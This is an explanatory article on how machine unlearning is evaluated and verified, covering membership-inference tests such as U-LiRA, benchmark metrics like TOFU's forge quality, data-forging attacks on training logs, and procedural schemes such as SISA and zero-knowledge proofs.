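A test that uses the same threshold for every photo can miss obvious differences between an unlearned model and a retrained one. Suppose a model that has unlearned a plain photo of a cat gives the label "cat" a probability of 99%, while a model retrained without the photo gives it 97%. For a photo of a cat in a costume, the figures are 60% and 30%. With a threshold of 80%, the tester would always class the plain photo as unlearned and the costumed one as never seen. With thresholds of 98% for the plain photo and 45% for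 the costumed one, the tester would be right about both.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues built a test of this kind, called U-LiRA, in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024). They trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 pictures. They ran unlearning on each classifier 40 separate times, each time on a different random set of 200 pictures from one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. They used half of these models to build the test and the other half as targets.

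For each picture, the test used 128 models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it. It fitted a bell curve to each group's logits for the correct label. To decide which group a target model belonged to, it computed the model's logit for the picture and chose the group whose curve was higher at that point.

Before any unlearning, both U-LiRA and the best single-rule test were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two strongest methods, the single-rule test was right less than 55% of the time, which would normally mean that unlearning had nearly succeeded. But U-LiRA beat guessing by two to three times as much as the single-rule test did. Both tests ranked the methods in a similar order, so the single-rule test, which needs less compute, can still help to choose between them.

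The gap was also large for a language model. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on ordinary questions and answers, along with 300 items they had written. These were random strings, invented private facts (such as Jane Doe's salary) and false answers (such as that the moon is partly cheese). They then tried to remove each type by further training on the other data. U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% for the private facts or the false answers. For the random strings, it fell at first but began to rise after two passes through the data. By then, the model's loss on the strings was so high that they stood out from strings it had never seen.

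Unlearning also affected people who had not asked for their data to be removed. With one method for the image classifiers, U-LiRA became better at recognising nearly 70% of the pictures in the retain set. Hayes and colleagues suggest this happens because many methods keep training on the retain set, which encourages overfitting.

Even a test fitted to one picture can't show for certain whether a particular model was trained on it. Hayes and colleagues chose a picture whose two bell curves were far apart and used U-LiRA to test 100 models that had unlearned it. The models differed only in the order of their training data, but the test wrongly classed ten as never trained on the picture.

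U-LiRA assumes that the attacker knows the training method and has access to the underlying data, which would be true of few real attackers. Hayes and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a privacy test should come as close as possible to the strongest attack. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes *RULI*, a more recent attack that also works example by example and measures both how well a method forgets and how much it leaks.

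### The right loss for each example

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, explain why many methods fail tests like U-LiRA. These methods raise the model's loss on the forget set, but the correct loss differs for each forgotten example. It is the loss a retrained model would have on that example, which nobody knows without retraining.

Suppose the original model gives a probability of 99% to the labels of both the ordinary cat photo and the one mislabeled "chair", so the loss, −ln(*p*), is 0.01 for each. A retrained model would give "cat" 98% for the first photo and "chair" 1% for the second, for losses of 0.02 and 4.6. If an engineer raises both losses to 2, the model gives each label about 14%. This overshoots on the first photo, which the model no longer recognises as a cat, and undershoots on the second, where the probability of "chair" is still 14 times that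 of the retrained model. The engineer could not have known from the original losses that the two should end up so far apart, because they were the same.

In a shorter account for general readers, Georgiev, Park and colleagues apply this to a language model that has to unlearn Harry Potter. The books include the sentence "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more". Similar sentences appear in many other texts, so a model that was never trained on the books might still assign this one a fairly high probability.

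Stopping separately for each example doesn't solve the problem, even when the targets are known. Hayes and colleagues tried this with the random strings, dropping each one from further unlearning once its loss passed the average for models trained without it. The losses of many dropped strings kept rising anyway, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a high loss. U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75%.

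Georgiev and colleagues measure the distance from the target with a score they call KLoM, short for "KL divergence of margins". The margin is a number that shows how strongly a classifier favours the correct label over the others. For an example *x*, they compute the margin in 100 retrained models and 100 unlearned ones, and sort the results into 20 bins. If *P*ᵢ is the share of retrained models in bin *i* and *Q*ᵢ is the share of unlearned models, the score is

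KLoM(*x*) = *P*₁ · ln(*P*₁/*Q*₁) + … + *P*₂₀ · ln(*P*₂₀/*Q*₂₀)

The score is zero if the retrained and unlearned models fill the bins in the same proportions. If 90% of the retrained models fall in one bin and 10% in another, while the unlearned models are evenly split between the two, the score is 0.37. Empty bins are given a tiny share instead of zero, which caps the score at about 12. The score is computed for forgotten, retained and unseen examples, and the 95th percentile is reported as well as the average, because the average can hide a few badly handled examples.

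KLoM fixes a flaw in U-LiRA. To save computation, Hayes and colleagues took both bell curves from models that had been through unlearning, including the models that had never seen the picture. Georgiev and colleagues point out that a useless method that always returns the same output would pass, because the attacker would guess "unlearned" every time and be right half the time, as with perfect forgetting. KLoM compares the unlearned models with retrained ones, so this method fails. But KLoM lacks the direct privacy meaning of ε, because it averages over outcomes and doesn't limit how revealing the rarest ones can be.

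By this measure, several earlier methods did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged. On one of nine CIFAR-10 forget sets, raising the loss on the forgotten pictures cut the model's accuracy to 11%, about the same as guessing among ten classes, while retrained models scored 88%.

### Scores for language models

Training hundreds of large language models is impractical, so the usual tests compare one unlearned model with one retrained model. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made even that comparison practical by testing only what a model learns in fine-tuning. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. A developer fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the model can't have read about them before, and retraining only means repeating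 the fine-tuning without the ones to be forgotten.

For each question *q* about a forgotten author, they compute a truth ratio:

*R* = (average of P(*a*′ | *q*)^(1/|*a*′|) over the wrong answers *a*′) / P(*ã* | *q*)^(1/|*ã*|)

P(*a* | *q*) is the probability that the model gives answer *a* to question *q*, and |*a*| is the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The exponent keeps long answers from looking unlikely just because they are long. The correct answer *ã* is a paraphrase, since fine-tuning makes the original wording unusually likely. GPT-4 also wrote five wrong answers in the same style. A model that has learned the answer has a low ratio.

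The benchmark then compares the ratios from the unlearned and retrained models with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, the test compares the share of each model's ratios at or below that value, and it finds the largest difference between the two shares. The forget quality is the test's *p*-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 counts as success.

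A high *p*-value can also result from having too few questions to detect a difference. Two authors supply only 40 questions, so the two shares can differ by about 0.3 before the test rejects a match at the usual 5% level. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the limit is about 0.1. The test also doesn't account for which ratio belongs to which question, so an unlearned model could have the right ratios attached to the wrong questions and still get a perfect score. The single-rule membership tests have the same weakness.

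Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, found a more serious failure. They tried to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget two of the authors by raising its loss on them. The base-10 logarithm of the forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03, where 0 is best. But when they asked about one author's parents, the model still answered, word for word, that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When they computed the score with the original answers instead of the paraphrases, it dropped to −31.05.

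This model had not passed the test. Its log *p*-value of −5.03 corresponds to a *p*-value below 1 in 100,000, which decisively rejects a match. The rise from −20.73 does not measure how much the model has forgotten.

Cho and colleagues propose a score called FADE, which uses answers sampled from the unlearned and retrained models instead of a fixed list. They draw 100 answers to each question from each model and measure how much less likely the other model is to give them. By this measure, many methods left the model further from the retrained one than it was before unlearning.

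They found a similar problem with image generators. The usual test measures the share of images that a classifier no longer recognises as being in a given style, such as Van Gogh's, and two unlearning methods scored 98% and 100%. But when prompted for a Van Gogh, models trained without any of his paintings still produced images in a consistent, though wrong, style, while the unlearned models produced images in mixed styles or none.

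Recent papers still use forget quality, including *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) and *TULIP* (2026), which also applies it to a dataset of invented sales contracts. However, the truth ratios in *TULIP* and *Replay What Matters* (2026) are not directly comparable, because *TULIP* takes the arithmetic mean of the wrong answers' probabilities and *Replay What Matters* takes the geometric mean.

A second benchmark, MUSE, scores privacy leakage with membership inference. As Yoon and colleagues describe it, the score depends on the attack's AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random forgotten text above a random unseen one. MUSE compares the unlearned model's AUC with that of a retrained model. This is better than aiming for an AUC of 0.5, because the forgotten and unseen texts may differ in ways unrelated to training.

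Other scores in the same benchmarks don't use a retrained model. TOFU's "model utility" combines nine measures of how well the model answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and world facts. MUSE's two memorisation scores measure how much the model's output overlaps with the original text or answer, and count less overlap as better. Yoon and colleagues add that some later papers use TOFU's questions but leave out the retrained model, and that two other benchmarks, RWKU and WMDP, never had one.

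### What a pass establishes

A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If a tester can reliably separate unlearned models from retrained ones, the method doesn't meet the definition for small ε, and no later test can change that. If she can't, she has shown only that she found no difference using the rules she tried on the outputs she recorded, for that forget set and number of models. The parameters may still hold the deleted material, which someone might recover with a little further training or carefully chosen questions. Both results concern the method, so checking a particular run still takes an audit.

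### When retraining is unaffordable

Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 took more than $100 million to train. At that price, the 512 retrained models of the NeurIPS competition would cost over $51 billion, and retraining even one model would make the unlearning pointless.

One way around this is to test only the last stage of training, as TOFU does. Hayes and colleagues did the same with PaLM 2, starting every model from the same pretrained one and repeating only the fine-tuning. The results then apply to data added in fine-tuning, not to the much larger pretraining data. A developer can also test a method on a small model, but has to assume it will work the same way on a large one.

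Georgiev and colleagues instead predict what a retrained model would output. They train many models on random subsets of the data and estimate how much each training example *i* contributes to the output on a given input *x*. If βᵢ(*x*) is that contribution, then

predicted output without the forget set = current output − (sum of βᵢ(*x*) over the forget set)

This method repeats the curator's subtraction with estimated contributions instead of exact ones. It then fine-tunes the original model to match the resulting predictions on the forget set and a small sample of the retain set, so each example has its own target. On image classifiers, the fine-tuned models came close to fully retrained ones, as measured by KLoM. When the targets were the outputs of real retrained models, fine-tuning took less than 5% of the computation of retraining.

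Estimating the contributions takes far more computation. Georgiev and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models to do it, though one set of estimates can serve many deletion requests. A shortcut that used a thousandth of the computation gave worse predictions but still beat earlier methods. Even the most efficient techniques take at least about as much computation as training the original model. Georgiev and colleagues have not extended their method to language models, which choose among many thousands of possible tokens at every step.

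The predictions could also replace retrained models in a test, but an inspector should not use the same predictions the developer used for unlearning. If a prediction is wrong, the unlearned model will have copied the error, and the test will count the error as a match.

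## The argument that identical models can come from different data

Thudi and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from a single model's parameters whether a company unlearned someone's data, because training with a record and training without it can produce exactly the same parameters. If so, a definition based only on parameters has to count the same model as both unlearned and not unlearned. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms.

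They compare a trained model to a Lego castle whose builder borrowed the bricks from friends. When one friend wants a brick back, the builder can take the castle apart and rebuild it without that brick, which corresponds to retraining. But if another friend has lent an identical brick that is still in the box, the builder could hand over that one and leave the castle alone. A builder who paints well could do the same with any brick by painting a spare to match.

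### Rewriting a log

Suppose the curator with the records 2, 4, 6 and 8 finds their mean by gradient descent, with the loss ½(*w* − *x*)² for a record *x*. The gradient is *w* − *x*, so the average gradient for a batch is *w* minus the batch's mean. The batches {2, 8} and {4, 6} both have a mean of 5, so they produce the same step from any starting point.

She starts the model at 0 and uses a step size of ½, so each step moves the model halfway to the batch's mean. In one run, her program happens to draw the batches in the third column.

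| Step | Model before | True batch | Rewritten batch | Model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | {2, 8} | {4, 6} | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | {4, 6} | {4, 6} | 3.75 |
| 3 | 3.75 | {2, 8} | {4, 6} | 4.375 |
| 4 | 4.375 | {4, 6} | {4, 6} | 4.6875 |

Someone then asks her to delete the 8. She replaces {2, 8} with {4, 6} in her notes and doesn't change the model. Anyone who recomputes the four steps will find every number correct and no 8.

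Her forgery depended on which batches the program happened to draw. If it had drawn {6, 8}, she could not have forged that step, because the batch's mean is 7 and none of her remaining records is above 6. She also could not have forged a batch of one record, because *x* can be computed from *w* and the gradient *w* − *x*.

The curator's table is a small training log. In general, a log lists the model's parameters after each step, called checkpoints, and the batch used to get from each checkpoint to the next. A verifier checks it by repeating every step from the logged checkpoint. If *g*(*w*, *B*) is the result of one step from parameters *w* on batch *B*, the log is valid when, for every step *t*,

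‖*w*ₜ₊₁ − *g*(*w*ₜ, *B*ₜ)‖ ≤ τ

The bars stand for the distance between two sets of parameters, and τ (tau) is the verifier's tolerance. She can't usually set τ to zero, because two machines may round their results differently.

A forging map turns every exact log on a dataset *D* into a valid log on another dataset *D*′ while keeping all the checkpoints. *D*′ forges *D* if such a map exists. When *D*′ is the retain set, the new log ends in the original model but contains nothing from the forget set. Thudi and colleagues prove that if each dataset forges the other with no error, training on either one can reach exactly the same models.

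### Why large batches help the forger

The curator found an exact match, but a forger needs only a match within τ. Near matches are common when batches are large, because an average over many examples depends little on which examples they are. Thudi and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect for two datasets drawn independently from the same source and divided into batches of *b* examples.

Let σ² be the variance of the parameters after one step on a single random example, added up over all the parameters. For a batch it falls to σ²/*b*. By Chebyshev's inequality, a step on a random batch lands more than τ/2 from the average step with probability at most

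*q* = 4σ²/(*b*τ²)

If a batch from *D* and at least one of the *n* batches in *D*′ both land within τ/2 of the average, they are within τ of each other, and one can replace the other. The probability of this is at least (1 − *q*)(1 − *q*ⁿ). For *D*′ to forge *D*, it has to work at every step of every possible log. With α possible logs of up to *m* steps each, the probability is at least

[(1 − *q*)(1 − *q*ⁿ)]^(*m*α)

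As *b* grows, *q* falls towards zero and the bound rises towards 1.

Suppose the curator has an unlimited supply of records, each equally likely to be 2, 4, 6 or 8. With her step size of ½, σ² is 1.25. Let τ be 0.2 and let *D*′ contain ten batches. With batches of 1,000, the bound is 87.5% for a single step but only about 1 in 630,000 for a log of 100 steps. With batches of 100,000, the bound for 100 steps rises to 88%. These figures are for one log, but if the program can choose among ten batches at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible logs. Guaranteeing even odds of forging all of them would take batches of more than 10¹⁰⁴ records. Real forgers have an easier task, since they need to rewrite only the log they have, and Chebyshev's inequality understates their chance of success.

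A batch can't be larger than the dataset, so in another theorem Thudi and colleagues let the forger keep collecting new examples. They prove that for any tolerance above zero and almost any dataset *D*, some larger dataset containing *D* can be forged by a dataset that shares no examples with it. They conclude that unlearning for minibatch training is not well defined in terms of models or logs, reasoning that a general definition fails if it fails for even one dataset.

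A company that receives a deletion request has already trained on *D*, with a batch size it can no longer change. The theorem is about an enlarged dataset, so it doesn't establish that the company could forge the log it has. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that they proved only that such cases exist and did not find out what they look like. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, add that nobody can collect data forever and that there are only finitely many digital images to collect.

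### Forging steps on handwritten digits

Thudi and colleagues also tried forging in practice. They trained LeNet5, a small image classifier with 61,706 parameters, on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. They chose training steps whose batch contained an image they wanted to delete. For each of these steps, they drew random batches from the other images, computed the checkpoint each batch would have produced, and kept the batch whose checkpoint was closest to the logged one.

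With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step missed the checkpoint by about 10⁻⁶, measured across all parameters together. Small batches gave errors several orders of magnitude larger, as the theorem suggests. Swapping single images in and out of the best batch reduced the error only slightly. The error stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when the replacements came from a pool of just 1,000 images, which suggests that a company could pretend to have deleted most of its dataset.

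Forging does not always take less computation than retraining. If the forger tries 400 batches for each step that used the image, removing one image from ten passes through the data takes 4,000 gradient steps. Retraining on MNIST with batches of 1,000 takes 600. With 60 million images, retraining would take 600,000 steps and forging would still take 4,000. Besides saving computation, a forger may want to keep the original model, and Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) point out in *The Measure of Deception* that forging allows this, whereas retraining might produce a noticeably different or worse model.

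### Why a log is not yet a proof

The obvious way to prove retraining is to hand over the training log. Proof-of-learning, an existing scheme, uses such logs to show that someone did the work of training a model. According to Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), its designers gave up cryptographic guarantees so that it could handle large networks, so a log might be faked.

Proof-of-learning was designed to expose people who steal a model and claim to have trained it. A thief has only the final parameters and must invent a training path that leads to them from a random start. Small errors build up during training, so this should be about as hard as training a model. A company that pretends to unlearn has a much easier task, because it has the true log and needs to change only the steps that used the deleted record. Thudi and colleagues present the corresponding scheme, "proof-of-unlearning", as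 a strawman. An honest company and a forger can both submit a valid log that omits the record.

They don't claim to defeat every way of checking a log, and they expect an arms race between better forgeries and better checks. Some forgeries don't require a search for matching batches. Suliman and colleagues describe an attack by Fang and colleagues that sets the learning rate so low that each new checkpoint is within the tolerance whatever data the log lists. A verifier might find such a low learning rate suspicious.

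### Single models and distributions

The curator's rewritten log proves that training on 2, 4 and 6 could have produced her model. A definition that requires only that retraining could have produced the model is therefore inadequate. The (ε, δ) definition also takes into account how often retraining would produce it.

Suppose her program draws a random pair of records at every step. After many steps, about half of the models trained on all four records are above 5. No model trained on only 2, 4 and 6 is above 5, because no pair of those records has a mean above 5. Leaving the original model in place therefore fails the definition for every ε unless δ is about a half, even though both kinds of training sometimes produce the same number. Some overlap of this kind makes approximate unlearning possible, as with the curator's noisy mean.

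Thudi and colleagues reply to the objection about distributions. If a forging map exists, the company knows which batches can stand in for which, so it can draw batches from the retain set in proportions that reproduce the original distribution of checkpoints.

Suppose two people each gave the curator an 8, so that her records are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 8, with a mean of 5.6. Her program draws one record at a time. If one of the two people withdraws, ordinary retraining on 2, 4, 6 and 8 would give models that average 5. But if the program draws the remaining 8 twice as often as each of the other records, the models have exactly the same distribution as before, with an average of 5.6. If that kind of retraining is the standard for comparison, leaving the original model unchanged counts as exact unlearning.

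To rule this out, we must define retraining as drawing every remaining record equally often. That constrains the procedure, and Thudi and colleagues say that any definition based on a model or a log will need constraints on the training process. But the formal definitions already include such a constraint. They compare the unlearned model with *A*(*D*∖*F*), where *A* is a particular training algorithm that follows the same rule for every dataset. An algorithm that doubles the weight of one person's record because somebody else withdrew is a different algorithm from *A*. The constraint applies only to the retraining used for comparison, so the company can still reach the required distribution by any steps it likes.

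The reply therefore doesn't refute the (ε, δ) definition, but it shows that the definition assumes the company has committed to its training algorithm before the request arrives. If the company could describe the algorithm afterwards, it could choose a description under which the model never needed to change, and an inspector with only the model would have no grounds to object.

A log might let her detect the altered rule. In 1,000 draws, the remaining 8 should come up about 250 times, but under the altered rule it would come up about 400 times, far more than chance could explain. The definition of a valid log doesn't restrict the order of the data, though Thudi and colleagues note that later work could add such a restriction. The curator's rewritten log would also look odd, since it uses the 4 and the 6 at every step and never the 2. In a large dataset with random draws, though, a forger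 could spread the replacements over thousands of examples so that none came up suspiciously often.

### Insisting on an exact match

Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, argues against allowing any tolerance when a verifier repeats a training step under the same conditions, because training is deterministic once the random seed, software and hardware are fixed. She and her co-authors developed a test that can prove that no other batch from the same dataset would have produced exactly the same step.

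The test fixes how many binary digits each number has after the point, because ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different totals when it adds the same numbers in a different order. Suppose two different batches of the same size have the same total gradient. Subtracting one total from the other leaves some examples' gradients with a plus sign and others with a minus sign, and these sum to zero for every parameter. Adding a binary number changes the last digit of a total in the same way as subtracting it. So if a forgery exists, the last digits of some group of examples' gradients must add up to an even number for every parameter.

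In a model with three parameters, the gradients of three examples might have the last digits (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Any group of these examples has an odd total for at least one parameter, so no forgery is possible. For a real network, a computer can check all the groups at once with Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving systems of equations.

Baluta applied the test to 55 checkpoints from three image classifiers, including LeNet5 on MNIST, and found that none could be forged in this way. Each check covered 25,600 training images, and a larger run on LeNet5 covered 51,200. A check took about 23 seconds for LeNet5 and over two and a half hours for a network with 5.7 million parameters.

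These results don't contradict the earlier experiment, because Thudi and colleagues accepted near matches. When Baluta kept fewer than 14 binary digits after the point, her test could no longer rule out a forgery at any of the five checkpoints she tried. She argues that near matches don't help a forger, because small differences grow as training continues. Adding the same gradients in a different order changed the parameters by less than 10⁻¹³, but after five more passes through the data, some parameters differed by 0.003 or more.

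That growth in error would expose a forger only if the verifier replayed the training from the beginning. A forged log keeps the original checkpoints, so the errors don't build up if she restarts from the logged checkpoint at every step. If she replays everything from the start, her results will also diverge from an honest log made on a different machine.

Baluta describes other limits of the test. It needs more parameters than examples, so it can't be used on the curator's model, which has one parameter and four records, or on a language model with 220 million parameters trained on 365 million documents. It also assumes that the forger has to use the original dataset and keep the original checkpoints. One step that can't be forged stops a company from rewriting that log, but a different series of checkpoints might still lead to the same final model.

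### How large an error is suspicious

Suliman and colleagues consider a tolerance of zero unrealistic when the verifier doesn't have the original hardware, so they asked whether a forged step has a larger error than an honest one. They trained four models, recomputed the steps ten times and recorded the largest differences, which they call the reproduction error. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, this error never exceeded about 10⁻⁶, and for LeNet5 with batches of 100 it was around 10⁻⁸.

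They then ran the forging attack of Thudi and colleagues and a later variant that performed about as well. The error in the forged steps was at least 10,000 times the largest reproduction error when every example in a batch had to be replaced, and from ten to nearly 100,000 times when only one did.

The error for a single example depended on the model's loss on it at that point in training. Once the model predicts an example well, the example's gradient is small, and another well-predicted example can replace it. Early in training, the gradient is large, and a good substitute is hard to find. A forger has to replace the example every time it appears, including in the first pass through the data. One bad match is enough for the verifier to reject the log.

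An error of 10⁻⁶ on LeNet5 is therefore small in absolute terms but about a hundred times what honest recomputation usually produces. The comparison is less clear when the hardware differs. When the software added numbers in a fixed order, recomputing LeNet5's steps on the same type of graphics chip gave no error, but switching between two types gave errors of up to about 10⁻⁶. A verifier who sets her tolerance at 10⁻⁸ could reject an honest company that trained on the other type of chip. If she raises it to 10⁻⁶, she may accept forgeries as good as the best that Thudi and colleagues reported.

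Less precise arithmetic also helps the forger. With bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, LeNet5's reproduction error rose to almost 10⁻⁴. When the forger had to replace one example in a batch of 100, some forged steps had errors no larger than those from reproducing the real steps.

### Exact forgeries from impossible data

The attacks so far chose replacements from the existing training data, but a forger could also make up new examples. The curator could replace {2, 8} with {1, 9} or {−10, 20}, since both also have a mean of 5. But if everyone knows that the records lie between 0 and 10, {−10, 20} will reveal the forgery.

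Suliman and colleagues found much the same with neural networks. They prove that a batch of one can't be forged exactly in a fully connected network (one in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next) when each example has a single definite label. Larger batches can be forged if the replacements may contain any numbers. In a single-layer network, a batch has infinitely many exact forgeries whenever its size exceeds the rank of the gradient (the number of independent columns in the gradient matrix). With ten classes the rank is at most ten, so almost any batch used in practice is large enough.

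A forger first chooses how far the network's prediction should be from the label for each new example and class. The forger then solves a system of linear equations for images that produce the required gradient with those errors, and finally adjusts the labels to produce the chosen errors. On handwritten digits and small colour pictures, the forged steps missed their targets by about 10⁻⁷, as small as ordinary rounding errors.

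A verifier who looked at the forged data would still reject it, because pixel values can fall outside the range 0 to 255 and an image's label can be a mixture of classes instead of a single class such as 3. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find an exact forgery with valid images and labels, and they conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

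Dixit and colleagues study how rare suitable replacements are. For a broad class of models, they prove that the volume of data points whose gradient is within a tolerance ε of a target shrinks at least as fast as ε^((*d*−*r*)/2), where *d* is the number of features in a data point and *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model. If *d* is 10 and *r* is 2, a tolerance ten times stricter makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. They infer that a forger would have to use very unusual data, which statistical tests on the listed batches could detect.

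This result is consistent with the theorem that large batches are easy to forge, because the two vary different things. Thudi and colleagues keep the tolerance fixed and let the batches grow until almost any batch will do, while Dixit and colleagues shrink the tolerance until almost none will. The verifier chooses the tolerance, but she can't make it stricter than her hardware allows. Forgers can also search for the data they need instead of relying on random draws.

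### What a verifier can rely on now

The later work has made logs more credible than Thudi and colleagues suggested. In most of the settings Suliman and colleagues tested, a verifier can detect the published forgeries if she knows the hardware, measures its reproduction error and checks that the listed data are valid. She is less able to detect them if the company trained in low precision or on machines she can't use. None of these papers contains an exact forgery made of valid images or rules one out for neural networks in general.

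Better logs help those who want to judge unlearning by its procedure, but they don't help an inspector who has only the final parameters. Checking them also takes a lot of computation. The experiments used networks of at most a few million parameters, and Suliman and colleagues note that recomputing every step may be impossible for a large language model. Some researchers hope to replace the recomputation with cryptographic proofs, but these must deal with forging too. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which proposes such a system, takes into account a forger who uses batches of a different size from the originals. Thudi and colleagues warn that even a perfect proof of which data went into each computation would not be enough, because a company could find its replacement batches first and then honestly compute with them.

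## Unlearning defined and audited as a procedure

A company that picks its replacement batches and then computes with them honestly has fully followed the instruction "retrain without this record". The flaw is in the instruction, which leaves the choice of batches to the company. A definition of unlearning by its steps has to specify them in enough detail to rule out that choice.

### What the specification has to fix

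In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues worked out much of what it takes to define and audit unlearning as a procedure. They assume the company may cheat to save computation or keep a better model. Before training, the company and its users agree on three functions, which set up the model, train it on new data and unlearn records. The functions are deterministic, with any random seed stored among the agreed settings, so the same inputs always give the same model. Each record also gets a unique identifier, so nobody can dispute which record an unlearning request refers to.

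Their scheme covers the inputs, the computation and the evidence, but not the disposal of what the company had before. It doesn't require the company to erase the old model, and they leave to other work the problem of proving that the company answers users with the new one. After someone asks the curator to delete the 8, a full specification for her mean would have four parts.

| What to fix | For the curator | What she could do if the specification omitted it |
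|---|---|---|
| Permitted inputs | The records 2, 4 and 6, each used once | Count the 6 several times to bring the mean closer to 5 |
| Computation | Add the records and divide by three | Choose whichever calculation returns 5 |
| Things to destroy | The 8, the old mean and the old sum | Keep a note from which anyone can work out the 8 |
| Evidence | A calculation that an auditor can check | Leave the 5 in place and say that she had recomputed it |

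A regulator that orders a company to delete a whole model also sets a procedure, but a very short one.

### SISA training

With some methods, developers plan for deletion before training, which makes the procedure easier to follow. The best known of these methods is SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed in *Machine Unlearning* (2019).

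Suppose a company has 12,000 records. It randomly splits them into three shards of 4,000 and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange nothing during training, so a record can affect only the model for its own shard. The company also divides each shard into two slices of 2,000. It trains the shard's model on one slice, saves the parameters, continues training on both slices, and saves the parameters again. The three models vote to classify a new case.

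If each stage is a single pass through its data, training one shard means processing 2,000 + 4,000 = 6,000 examples, and training all three means processing 18,000. If someone asks the company to delete a record from the later slice of shard B, the company returns to the parameters it saved before adding that slice and repeats the last stage on the 3,999 remaining records. If the record was in the earlier slice, both saved versions depend on it, so the company has to restart shard B from random parameters and process 1,999 + 3,999 = 5,998 examples. Either way, it leaves the models for shards A and C alone. An average deletion requires processing about 5,000 examples, so it is 3.6 times as fast as retraining everything.

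Extra slices help less than extra shards. With *R* slices, an average deletion takes a fraction 2/3 + 1/(3*R*) of the work of retraining the shard, so slicing can never make it more than 1.5 times as fast. With *S* shards, a single deletion is *S* times as fast, but the advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. If the company processes *K* requests in one batch, the expected number of examples it has to retrain on, out of *N*, is

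*N* · [1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*] − *K*

With 20 shards and 60 requests, that is about 95% of the data.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It processed eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, it processed 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast. The share of photographs for which the correct label was among the top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points, because each model saw few examples of each class. Starting from a network trained on other images reduces this loss, but the guarantee doesn't cover those images.

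A request to remove a whole class affects every shard if the company assigned records to shards at random. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, describes a successor to SISA that divides the data by class instead. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) also adapts SISA to removing whole classes.

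Bourtoule and colleagues define success by the end state, exact unlearning. Because models trained on different data can have the same parameters, they offer the algorithm as evidence rather than the model. The algorithm guarantees the right distribution of models if the company implements it correctly. They assume the company is honest and suggest that it could release its code for the authorities to audit. An auditor who reads the code can confirm that it would delete a record, but not that the company ran it.

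### Proving that a computation took place

Cryptography can supply the missing evidence. A commitment is like a sealed envelope whose contents the company can't change and nobody else can read. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can show a verifier that a statement about those contents is true without revealing anything else.

In Eisenhofer and colleagues' scheme, the company publishes a commitment to its model and dataset after every update, with a proof that it obtained the new model by running the agreed function. Each person who asked for a deletion also gets a proof that their record is not in the current dataset. The list of deleted records can only grow, and every later proof covers the whole list. Otherwise, a company could prove that it had deleted a record and later put it back. Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented the scheme for linear regression, logistic regression and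 simple neural networks.

*zkUnlearner* does the same with a mask. Each record has a committed bit, 1 to keep it or 0 to delete it, and the calculation multiplies the record's contribution to the gradient by its bit. With the bits 1, 1, 1 and 0, the curator's mean becomes (2 + 4 + 6 + 0)/(1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 4. The company must combine each new mask with the previous one so that a 0 never turns back into a 1. Outsiders can't see which records the company has deleted or how many.

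Neither scheme would stop forgery if the company could still choose its batches. *zkUnlearner* therefore selects the records in each batch using a verifiable random function, which produces unpredictable numbers and a proof that the company computed them correctly. With 1,024 records and batches of ten, a forger who can choose freely has about 3 × 10²³ batches to search for a good match, but one who must use the randomly selected batches has about 103 in each pass through the data. Some of those could still match by chance. *zkUnlearner* doesn't quantify this risk, which depends on the model, the data and how close a match has to be.

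Random batches don't help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted record, because a truly random draw will eventually include the near-copy. The company must therefore also prove, for every record in a batch, whether its gradient is within a set distance of the deleted record's. This identifies near-copies but doesn't settle what to do about them. They may belong to other people who want to stay in the data, and a malicious user could request deletions to get legitimate records removed.

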